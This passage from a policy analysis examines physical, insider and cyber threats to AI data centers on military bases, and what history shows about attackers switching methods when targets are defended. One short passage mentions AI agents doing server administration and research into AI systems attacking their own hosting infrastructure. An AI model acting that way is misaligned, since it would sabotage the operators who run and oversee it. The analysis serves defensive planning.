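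A lease can add its own conditions. Under the Army's November 2026 request, a bidder must be a company organized in the US with majority American ownership and control, the National Law Review reports. The request also restricts the purchase of certain batteries. SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary behind the Portsmouth campus, might have trouble meeting the Army's ownership test. The Energy Department also asked for proposals from US companies for Oak Ridge, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers*.

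Most of the well-known procurement bans concern what the government buys:

- Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act bars agencies from buying telecommunications and camera equipment from five Chinese companies, or contracting with companies that use it.
- Section 5949 of the 2023 act will bar purchases of products containing chips from three Chinese makers, starting in December 2027.
- The 1260H list names Chinese companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military. Since June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign purchase contracts with them.

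A government purchase can therefore come with strict conditions. One defense call for solutions, published by P2SC, requires vendors to show that all their hardware, software and firmware comply with these laws and that no component comes from a company on the 1260H list.

Those purchasing rules do not normally apply to a lease in which the government is only the landlord. In Alaska, for instance, the Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* bars bidders from including government purchases of power or computing in their plans. Doran and colleagues add that the government can also pay for work through grants and research agreements, which have their own compliance terms. A developer that gives false information under such an agreement can lose the right to bid for federal contracts.

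| Rule | Commercial tenant with no government customer | Government customer | Classified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | If a foreign investor is involved | Same | Same |
| Limits on selling certain equipment in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sourcing and ownership terms in the lease | Yes, if the lease contains them | Same | Same |
| Section 889, section 5949, 1260H list | Not because of the lease alone | Yes | Yes |
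| Review of foreign influence over a cleared company | No | Only for classified work | Yes |
| Federal standards for building secure rooms | No | Usually no | Yes, for the most sensitive intelligence |

The Army cites Intelligence Community Directive 705, one of the standards for secure rooms, for its preferred kind of campus. These standards call for a construction security plan and, inside the United States, generally limit the work to American companies and US persons (citizens and certain permanent residents). They address part of what went wrong in Moscow. If a tenant builds one secure hall for the Army and ten ordinary halls for commercial customers, only the secure hall would have to meet the standards.

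A tenant may still remove equipment that no law forbids. Duke Energy had installed batteries from the Chinese company CATL on leased land at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. It disconnected them in December 2023 after members of Congress objected, and later agreed to replace them. CATL denied that the batteries posed a security risk. The law that bars the Pentagon from buying CATL batteries takes effect in October 2027.

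Rules based on a supplier's nationality make it harder for a rival government to give orders to the manufacturer, but they do not detect tampering with a particular machine. Strict rules also leave fewer suppliers, which makes each one a more valuable target for infiltration.

### Background checks, clearances and the two-person rule

Four measures reduce insider risk. A background check looks for criminal convictions, false identities and similar warning signs before someone starts work. A security clearance is government permission to see classified information, granted after a deeper investigation of a person's finances, foreign contacts and conduct. Under a two-person rule, nobody may do a sensitive task alone. Access logs record who opened a door or changed a setting.

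The number of people with access matters as much as how carefully the owner chooses them. Suppose one worker in 10,000 would sabotage the site if he had the chance, and that screening would remove half of such people. (Both numbers are invented.)

| People with access | At least one saboteur, no screening | At least one saboteur, with screening | At least two saboteurs, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|
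| 50 | 0.5% | 0.25% | Under 0.01% |
| 500 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 22% | 9% |

In this example, cutting the workforce with access from 5,000 to 500 helps more than screening all 5,000. A two-person rule is very effective (last column) because an attacker needs two willing people who work the same shift. The calculation assumes that workers turn disloyal independently of one another, which could fail if a foreign intelligence service recruited one technician and asked him to recruit his partner.

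The military has long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In 2013, after Edward Snowden copied a large number of classified files while working as a contractor, the NSA announced a similar rule for its system administrators. Snowden had a Top Secret clearance, so an extensive background investigation had not been enough to prevent the theft. A data center could require two engineers to approve any change to the cooling controls or to the firmware on all its servers, but pairing up every electrician during construction would be impractical.

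Access logs mainly raise q, the chance of attribution. In the worked example, the insider method had a net value of 5 because the rival expected only a 0.2 chance that Washington would identify it. If better logs doubled q to 0.4, the net value would fall to −1 and the rival would not try. Logs can identify the technician without showing who paid him, so investigators would need other evidence to hold a foreign government responsible.

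At a commercial site, the tenant decides most of these matters. If the U.S. Air Force cannot move the base's fence to exclude the site, workers must also meet the base's security requirements. These usually include proof of identity and a check of criminal records and terrorist watch lists, but they do not amount to a security clearance.

| Group | Leased site outside the moved fence | Leased site inside the base fence | Classified facility |
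|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Whatever the employer requires | Also the base's gate checks | Generally US persons, working under a security plan |
| Data center technicians | Whatever the tenant requires | Also the base's gate checks | Clearances |
| Visiting vendors | Tenant's escort rules | Also the base's gate checks or an escort | Clearances or constant escort |
| Remote administrators | Whatever the employer requires | Same, since they never reach the gate | Clearances and approved workplaces |

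A tenant can get clearances for its staff only if a federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company and the company needs access to classified information. Private employers can check criminal records and past jobs, but they cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting adapted to advanced AI as one of their priorities. Such vetting could fill part of this gap if Congress or the agencies extended it to purely commercial work.

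Remote administrators are the hardest group for a base to protect itself from. A vendor's engineer who adjusts chillers from an office abroad may have more power over the site than a guard at its gate. Some companies are also handing routine administration to AI agents, which background checks cannot screen. Gekker and colleagues' panel gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to research into AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure. The practical defense against both human administrators and AI agents is to limit which commands they can give without someone else's approval.

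### The fire aboard USS Miami

On May 23, 2012, Casey James Fury, a civilian painter and sandblaster, set fire to the submarine USS Miami at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine. He lit a bag of rags with a lighter and left it on a bunk, according to CBS News' *Man jailed for setting fire to nuclear submarine*. He had been working in the torpedo room, so he did not need to get past anyone.

Fury set the fire because he wanted to go home, not on behalf of a foreign power. He told investigators that anxiety had led him to do it, WBUR's *Worker Charged With Arson In Maine Sub Fire* (2012) reported, and he apologized at his sentencing. His only previous trouble with the law was a drunken-driving arrest, so an ordinary criminal-record check would have given little warning.

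More than 100 firefighters needed 12 hours to put out the fire, and seven people were hurt. The first damage estimate was about $450 million. By August 2013 the Navy had found more damage and raised the repair estimate to $700 million, then abandoned the repair because of budget cuts, according to Seacoastonline's *Shipyard Formally Decommissioning USS Miami* (2014). The submarine never returned to service. A judge sentenced Fury to just over 17 years in prison and ordered him to pay $400 million in restitution.

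In the inequality used earlier, C was close to zero for Fury. A rival state would have to spend much more to find, recruit and direct someone in his position, and it could not count on a small fire spreading so far. But one approved worker with a lighter caused more damage than the rifle attack on the Metcalf substation, which did about $15 million worth. About three weeks later, before investigators had charged him with the first fire, he set a second, harmless one beside the damaged submarine.

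Data centers are also vulnerable to fire, especially during construction, when builders may not yet have connected the sprinklers and packing material can pile up in the halls. Temporary smoke detectors, daily waste removal and working fire barriers cost little and reduce the damage, whether a foreign agent, an anxious employee or a careless welder started the fire.

### Whether a base reduces the number of people with access

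Many people have access to a private campus. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has employed several thousand construction workers at a time, far more than will run the finished buildings. Moving the same project to a military base would not reduce the number of electricians or concrete suppliers it needs.

A base can keep out people with certain criminal records and anyone the commander has barred. This helps most after a dismissal, because a former employee who still has a tenant's badge would also have to get through the base gate. The benefit disappears if the Air Force moves the fence to give the data center its own entrance.

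Being on a base also adds to the number of people with access to the data center. Government inspectors can enter under the terms of the lease, and military police and firefighters may need keys or codes for emergencies. If the data center's power plant has to supply the base during an outage, base engineers will need some access to the equipment that connects the two. These people have usually passed stricter checks than a construction worker, but the tenant does not choose or supervise them. Soldiers elsewhere on the base add to this group only if they are allowed through the tenant's own fence and doors.

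Hosting a data center can also put the base at risk. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at CNAS, said in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) that admitting many people to a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage." She worried about nearby training and test facilities, including those at Edwards, where the Air Force flies experimental aircraft. A spokesperson said the Air Force would take proper precautions to protect the base. The simplest precaution is to move the fence so that the data center sits outside it, which protects the base from the tenant's workers but means the tenant has to screen them on its own.

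Putting a commercial data center on a military base probably changes its insider risk very little. A classified campus would be different, because its rules would cover who builds it as well as who works there. Those rules make construction slower and more expensive, and a company could follow most of them on private land.

### Sabotage of AI training and data centers

An insider has already sabotaged AI training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, but sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). He had permission to use the computing cluster, so physical barriers would not have stopped him.

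Former employees can do similar damage if the company does not cancel their access. In September 2018, five months after resigning from Cisco, the engineer Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh deleted 456 virtual machines (software-based computers) that supported its Webex video-meeting service. The machines ran in Amazon's data centers. Cisco spent about $1.4 million repairing the damage and refunded customers more than $1 million. A court sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison. Neither he nor the ByteDance intern is known to have worked for a foreign government.

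The evidence for a well-known claim about tampered servers is much weaker. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that Amazon and Apple had found them. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. The article also described espionage rather than sabotage.

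A closer parallel is Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which has air defenses and armed guards. The head of Iran's nuclear agency said in 2007 that someone had tampered with imported power supplies, which failed the previous year and destroyed about 50 centrifuges. Iran's government had reasons to blame foreign enemies, though its nuclear program has certainly been a target of sabotage. Data centers use the same general kind of power supply to keep servers running when the grid fails.

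Public cases are a poor guide to how often such sabotage happens, because the failure of a tampered component can look like an ordinary breakdown. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An operator that replaces broken parts without examining them might never notice a few deliberate failures. Keeping failed parts and comparing them by supplier and production batch would make a pattern easier to find, and would give investigators something to examine if they suspected a rival.

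## Whether defended targets push attackers toward other methods

In the worked example, a rival whose drones could no longer get through immediately switched to a cyberattack. If real states behave this way, jammers and fences at a base will push more of them to target a data center's network, suppliers and staff. Most of the research on this question concerns hijackers and burglars, because their crimes are frequent enough to count. Among states, the closest case is the American and Israeli campaign against Iran's nuclear program.

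### Four kinds of substitution

A rival that finds a data center well defended can change the method, target, size or timing of its attack. Each change would leave different evidence.

| Change | Example | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another method | A cyberattack instead of drones | Cyberattacks rise at sites that install jammers, and rise less at other sites | Defended sites are also the most valuable ones |
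| Another target | Drones sent to an undefended private campus | Attacks on private campuses rise as attacks on bases fall | The rival preferred private campuses anyway |
| A larger attack | Missiles instead of drones | Plans or weapons purchases that cite the defenses as the reason | The conflict grew for other reasons |
| An earlier attack | Arson during construction | Attacks cluster just before the defenses start working | Building sites are easier to attack and burn |

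A state that already preferred covert methods can look as if defenses pushed it toward them. Suppose a state breaks into the networks of ten well-defended data centers and sends drones to none of them. The defenses may have pushed it from drones to hacking, or it might have chosen hacking even without them, because malicious code is cheap and hard to trace. To tell which, an analyst has to compare defended sites with undefended ones, or look at what the state did before the defenses existed.

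States can also use several methods at once. If a cyberattack follows the arrival of jammers, the attacker may have been preparing it for years.

### Metal detectors and embassy walls

American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, mostly with metal detectors. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) found that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976 and that hijackings fell substantially.

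In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied whether such policies led terrorists to switch to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational attacks, which involve people or property from more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. They modeled several types of attack together, so that the number of kidnappings in one quarter could depend on earlier hijackings as well as earlier kidnappings. They tested whether the numbers shifted after each of six policies began.

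Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do, and move to similar types of attack when one type requires more resources.

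*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) pooled the results of Landes, Enders and Sandler and three other studies. On average, airport security was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. Across all the results, the average effect was about one fewer attack per period, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At face value, terrorists replaced almost every hijacking they gave up with another kind of attack.

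However, these averages are rough. Most of the studies counted attacks by quarter, but one counted them by month. Enders and Sandler worked on three of the five studies, which used much the same records, so the results are not independent. A kidnapping also counts the same as a mass killing. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, warns that the findings may not apply to current airport security because nearly all the data predate 1989.

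Other changes in the early 1970s may also have reduced hijackings. Landes found that courts sentenced convicted hijackers to an average of almost 30 years in 1972–74, after several years of lighter sentences. In February 1973 Cuba, a favorite destination for hijackers, agreed with the United States to prosecute them or send them back. The rise in other attacks could have separate causes too. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (2010), Clauset, Heger and colleagues use the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to argue that competition between groups, public opinion and political events also influence whether groups turn to terrorism.

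*Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) later confirmed that hijacking attempts became less likely after airports added metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. But when terrorists were separated from other hijackers, such as people fleeing to Cuba or demanding ransom, the measures had a significant effect only on the non-terrorists. This suggests that similar defenses may not deter states, which are closer to the terrorists in planning and commitment.

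The embassy results are closer to the problem of a guarded data center. Enders and Sandler found that stronger embassy security reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler 2001) added that the earlier attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, while the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. According to the National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of buildings may have meant fewer incidents but a greater human toll.

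The result for fortified embassies and protected diplomats is less certain than the one for airports. Lum and colleagues pooled the findings and estimated an average effect of 0.45 fewer attacks per period, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 fewer to 1.3 more. They saw no clear pattern in which kinds of attack rose or fell. Their search found more than 20,000 documents on terrorism, but only seven studies of countermeasures met their standards.

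### Crime around protected places

Criminologists have far more cases to work with. In a 2009 review, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, cameras and street lighting that make a crime harder to commit in a particular place. The review covered 574 checks for side effects. In 26% of these, crime moved elsewhere or changed form (displacement). In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover (diffusion of benefits).

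Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented in only 13 of the studies. When crime moved elsewhere, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected place. In 2011, Bowers and several colleagues reviewed policing focused on small areas and again found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

One explanation for the spillover benefits is that offenders do not know exactly where the protection ends. A burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may avoid the next street too. A rival state might avoid several campuses if it could not tell which had jammers. But a state can buy satellite pictures, read contract notices and send someone to look, so its uncertainty would probably be smaller and shorter-lived than a burglar's.

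Most burglars take opportunities near home, and many give up when the easy ones disappear. But a state that wants to delay a particular training run has a reason to keep trying. It already has cyber units, recruiters and missile forces, so it can change methods more easily than a burglar or a small terrorist group can.

States differ from terrorists in ways that could also make substitution weaker. A terrorist group that wants publicity can attack almost any airliner or embassy, but a state targeting a company's best model has only one campus to attack if the company trains the model at a single site. States also have territory and economies to lose in retaliation. Governments keep their sponsorship of attacks secret, so Enders and Sandler's records do not identify state-sponsored attacks and cannot show whether states switched more or less than independent groups did.

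### Dividing defenses between two campuses

A defender who expects the attacker to switch targets should divide its money differently. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2007), models this choice. In its simplest case, money spent at one site does not protect any other. In Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), the defender divides its resources first, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. This order fits data centers fairly well, because a rival can see fences and radars before it acts.

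The defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible. Suppose a campus on a military base is worth 100 to the rival and a private campus is worth 60. An attack on either succeeds 90% of the time without defenses, and every $10 million spent at a site lowers that chance by ten percentage points. The defender has $60 million. (These numbers are invented, and for now they leave out the rival's costs and the risk of retaliation.)

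| Spending on the base campus | Spending on the private campus | Rival's expected gain, base | Rival's expected gain, private | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 90 | 54 | Base |
| $60 million | $0 | 30 | 54 | Private |
| $30 million | $30 million | 60 | 36 | Base |
| $45 million | $15 million | 45 | 45 | Either |

Spending all $60 million on the base lowers the rival's best expected gain from 90 to 54. The first $36 million achieves that whole reduction. After that, the private campus is the better target, so spending the other $24 million on the base doesn't lower the rival's best gain any further. The best split is $45 million for the base and $15 million for the private campus, which lowers the rival's best gain to 45.

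The threat of retaliation changes how the defender should divide the money. If the rival's expected loss from retaliation were 10 for attacking the base and zero for attacking the private campus, it would be indifferent between them when the defender spent about $39 million on the base and $21 million on the campus. Military status already gives the base some protection, so the campus should get a larger share than it would without the threat of retaliation.

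In practice, nobody controls such a budget, because the military and the companies pay separately. Enders and Sandler pointed out in 2001 that a government may overspend on deterrence to push attacks into other countries. A campus owner has a similar incentive, since an attack that moves to a competitor's site does the owner little harm. The country may gain much less than the owner does when an attack moves this way.

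Powell also considers measures that protect every site, such as intelligence and border defense. In the example, spending another $10 million on site defenses, divided well between the campuses, would lower the rival's best gain by 3.75. Intelligence that made attacks on both campuses a tenth less likely to succeed would lower that gain by 4.5, as much as about $12 million of site defenses would. Intelligence like this would also leave the rival with no weaker campus to switch to.

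Defenders often know more about their weaknesses than attackers do, which creates a dilemma that Powell (2007) describes in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*. Extra protection at a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it can also show the attacker that the site is weak. For example, if a campus suddenly built walls around its only substation, attackers could infer that its power supply is vulnerable.

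In 2008 the security specialist Bruce Schneier recommended a paper arguing that protection makes sense only when a defender can cover an entire class of targets and the loss of one would have very large consequences. The United States has thousands of data centers, too many to protect them all against drones. The gigawatt campuses that companies plan for training AI models might meet both conditions, because there are few of them and each costs tens of billions of dollars.

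A rival could instead attack what data centers depend on. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as things a state might degrade by physical, cyber or economic means to hold back another state's AI. Their model diagrams causes and effects without measured probabilities, so it shows a rival's options but not how likely the rival is to use them.

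### Attacks on Iran's nuclear program

Burial and air defense seem to have pushed the attackers of Iran's nuclear program toward covert methods. Iran built its main uranium enrichment plant at Natanz partly underground and surrounded it with anti-aircraft guns, and for almost two decades the attacks on the program were covert. By contrast, Israel bombed two above-ground reactors, Iraq's Osirak in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, each in a single raid.

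Israel appears to have tried covert methods first even against a reactor that it could bomb, Iraq's Osirak. In 1979, two years before Israel bombed it, saboteurs damaged parts of the reactor in a French warehouse. In 1980 a leading scientist from the Iraqi program was killed in Paris. Historians generally blame Israeli intelligence for both.

The planning for an attack on Natanz gives better evidence of what burial did. Because the site was buried, Israel depended on American weapons to attack it. In 2008, according to a New York Times report the following January, Israel asked President George W. Bush for bombs that could penetrate deep underground. Bush refused, partly because he feared retaliation and a wider war, and told the Israelis about covert operations against Iran's nuclear program.

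The best known of the covert operations was Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together. It changed the speed of the centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) while showing the operators normal readings. The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the attackers had to get the code inside on contractors' equipment or portable drives. Stuxnet probably wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

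Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and the nuclear program's leading figure, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020. Like the diplomats in Enders and Sandler's study, the scientists were vulnerable when they left guarded buildings. But the first killings overlapped with Stuxnet, so the attackers were using both methods together rather than waiting for one to fail before trying the other.

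Attacks on equipment outside the protected halls look more like substitution. Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, lies deep inside a mountain. In August 2012, according to the head of Iran's atomic agency, explosives cut its power lines. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed an above-ground centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and another in April 2021 cut power to the underground halls there. Data centers also depend on power lines and equipment outside their protected halls.

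Iran also changed its behavior. After the 2020 explosion, it said it would build a new workshop inside a mountain, and within a week of the 2021 explosion, it began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. Sabotage may therefore have slowed production while pushing Iran to bury facilities deeper and do riskier work.

Fordow also created pressure for an earlier attack. Around 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity," where its facilities would be too well protected for Israel to bomb effectively. This is the clearest known example of a leader citing a rival's unfinished defenses as a reason to strike soon. Israel did not strike then. Washington opposed an attack, and the United States could wait longer because it had bigger bombs.

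Israel finally bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It had destroyed several of the country's best air defense systems the previous October, and it opened the new campaign by attacking more of them, partly with drones that its agents launched inside Iran. American bombers then dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that officials who studied the buried site at Fordow in 2009 found that no American weapon could destroy it, so they worked on developing this larger one.

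The damage was severe, but its effect on the program is disputed. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Afterwards, international inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

The campaign that began in February 2026 was much larger and also aimed at Iran's missiles, navy and leaders. In its first days, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz but no new damage to the plant itself. Because its aims were so much broader, the campaign is weak evidence of how burial alone affects the scale of an attack.

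| Episode | Did the defenses redirect the attacker? | Did they delay it? | Did they raise the scale of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, to 2010 | Partly, though fear of war mattered too | Probably delayed air strikes | No |
| Killings of scientists, 2010–2020 | Possibly, but similar killings occurred in the Iraqi case | Unclear | No |
| Sabotage of power and workshops, 2012–2021 | Probably, toward exposed equipment | Unclear | Slightly |
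| Air strikes, 2025 | No | Yes, probably by years | Yes, with heavier bombs and attacks on air defenses |
| Air strikes, 2026 | No | Unclear | Unclear, since the war had wider aims |

The main rival explanation for the delay is fear of retaliation. For years Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had tens of thousands of rockets that it could fire at Israel if Israel bombed Iran. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and also damaged Iran's air defenses. An attack on Iran was then both more likely to succeed and less likely to bring heavy retaliation, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which change mattered more.

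Iran was also much weaker than its attackers. A rival considering bombing a data center in Texas would be weaker than the United States, so escalation to air strikes is much less likely than it was against Iran.

### Russian sabotage in Europe

If states choose covert methods mainly to avoid retaliation, they should use them even against targets with little or no defense. Recent sabotage in Europe attributed to Russia, which denies involvement, fits this prediction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 suspected Russian attacks there in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

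Many of the targets had ordinary commercial security at best. In March 2024, men recruited online for Russia's Wagner Group burned a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. In May, a fire destroyed a large Warsaw shopping center, and Polish investigators blamed Russian intelligence. In July, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at delivery centers in Germany, Britain and Poland. The attackers used arson even though no missile defense protected these buildings.

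The risk of war with NATO explains Russia's choice between open attack and sabotage much better than air defenses do. Russia openly fires missiles and drones at Ukrainian factories and power stations, some of which have Patriot batteries nearby. In Germany and Poland, which also supply Ukraine's army, it has relied on deniable sabotage. If air defenses determined the method, Russia would have more reason to use covert sabotage in Ukraine than against a warehouse in London.

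Russia's preference for covert methods also predates the recent increase in European security. Czech authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence officers blew up ammunition depots at Vrbětice in 2014, killing two people. The depots were guarded, so Russia's covert methods are not limited to soft targets. In April 2024, German police arrested two men whom prosecutors accused of scouting sites for Russian sabotage, including facilities of the American armed forces. Those sites were still possible targets despite being guarded, although the arrests came before any attack on them.

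In one case, an attacker does seem to have substituted one method for another. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers, and Russia relied more on people it recruited online, often for small payments. These recruits were less skilled, and the police caught many of them. The expulsions probably lowered the quality of the attacks, but the number of attacks rose.

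Russian sabotage is an imperfect guide to how China might treat American data centers. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, which European governments were supporting, and it had little trade or goodwill left to lose. The count of attacks also leaves out plots that the police never discovered and may include some that Russia did not order. But the differences in the comparison with Ukraine are too large for these errors to explain.

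### Which shifts are likely for data centers

The most likely change is a shift toward cyberattacks, corrupted parts and insiders, but base defenses would cause only some of it. China was inside American utility networks before companies began planning data centers on bases. Drone jammers would increase this activity mainly if a rival had seriously considered using drones and then moved the money and people to covert work. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed as open research questions what the main methods of sabotaging AI projects are and how well they would work.

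If a rival might have chosen another method anyway, substitution does less harm, but physical defenses also bring less benefit. In the worked example, jammers cut expected damage from 60 to 25 against a rival that would otherwise have sent drones. If there is only a 30% chance that the rival would have sent drones, and a 70% chance that it would have used the cyberattack anyway, expected damage without jammers is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 25, or 35.5. With jammers it is 25, so they prevent 10.5 rather than 35. After accounting for the switch to a cyberattack, jammers prevent 58% of the expected drone damage in both cases, but there is much less of that damage in the second case.

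Whether a rival switches to another campus depends on what it wants. If it hopes to frighten investors or slow the American AI industry generally, attacking a private campus with no jammers would serve almost as well as attacking one on a base, with less risk of military retaliation. In the two-campus example, protecting only the base reduced the rival's best gain by 40%. If the private campus had been worth 90 to the rival instead of 60, the reduction would have been 10%. A rival that wants to stop one company's most advanced training run has fewer alternatives, so defending its preferred target reduces its best gain by more.

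A larger attack is unlikely in peacetime because it would risk war. Iran's experience suggests that a state can still decide to attack when it thinks the stakes are very high and retaliation has become manageable. The fears behind mutual assured AI malfunction could raise the stakes that high, but an ordinary commercial campus almost certainly would not.

A smaller attack before the defenses are finished is plausible. Barak's warning shows that leaders notice when a target is about to become harder to hit, and a rival would have several years to act during construction. Arson or tampering in that period would cost little and be easy to deny, but it would destroy much less if most of the chips had not yet arrived. If the builder installed fences, cameras and fire protection before the servers, the site would be both valuable and poorly defended only briefly.
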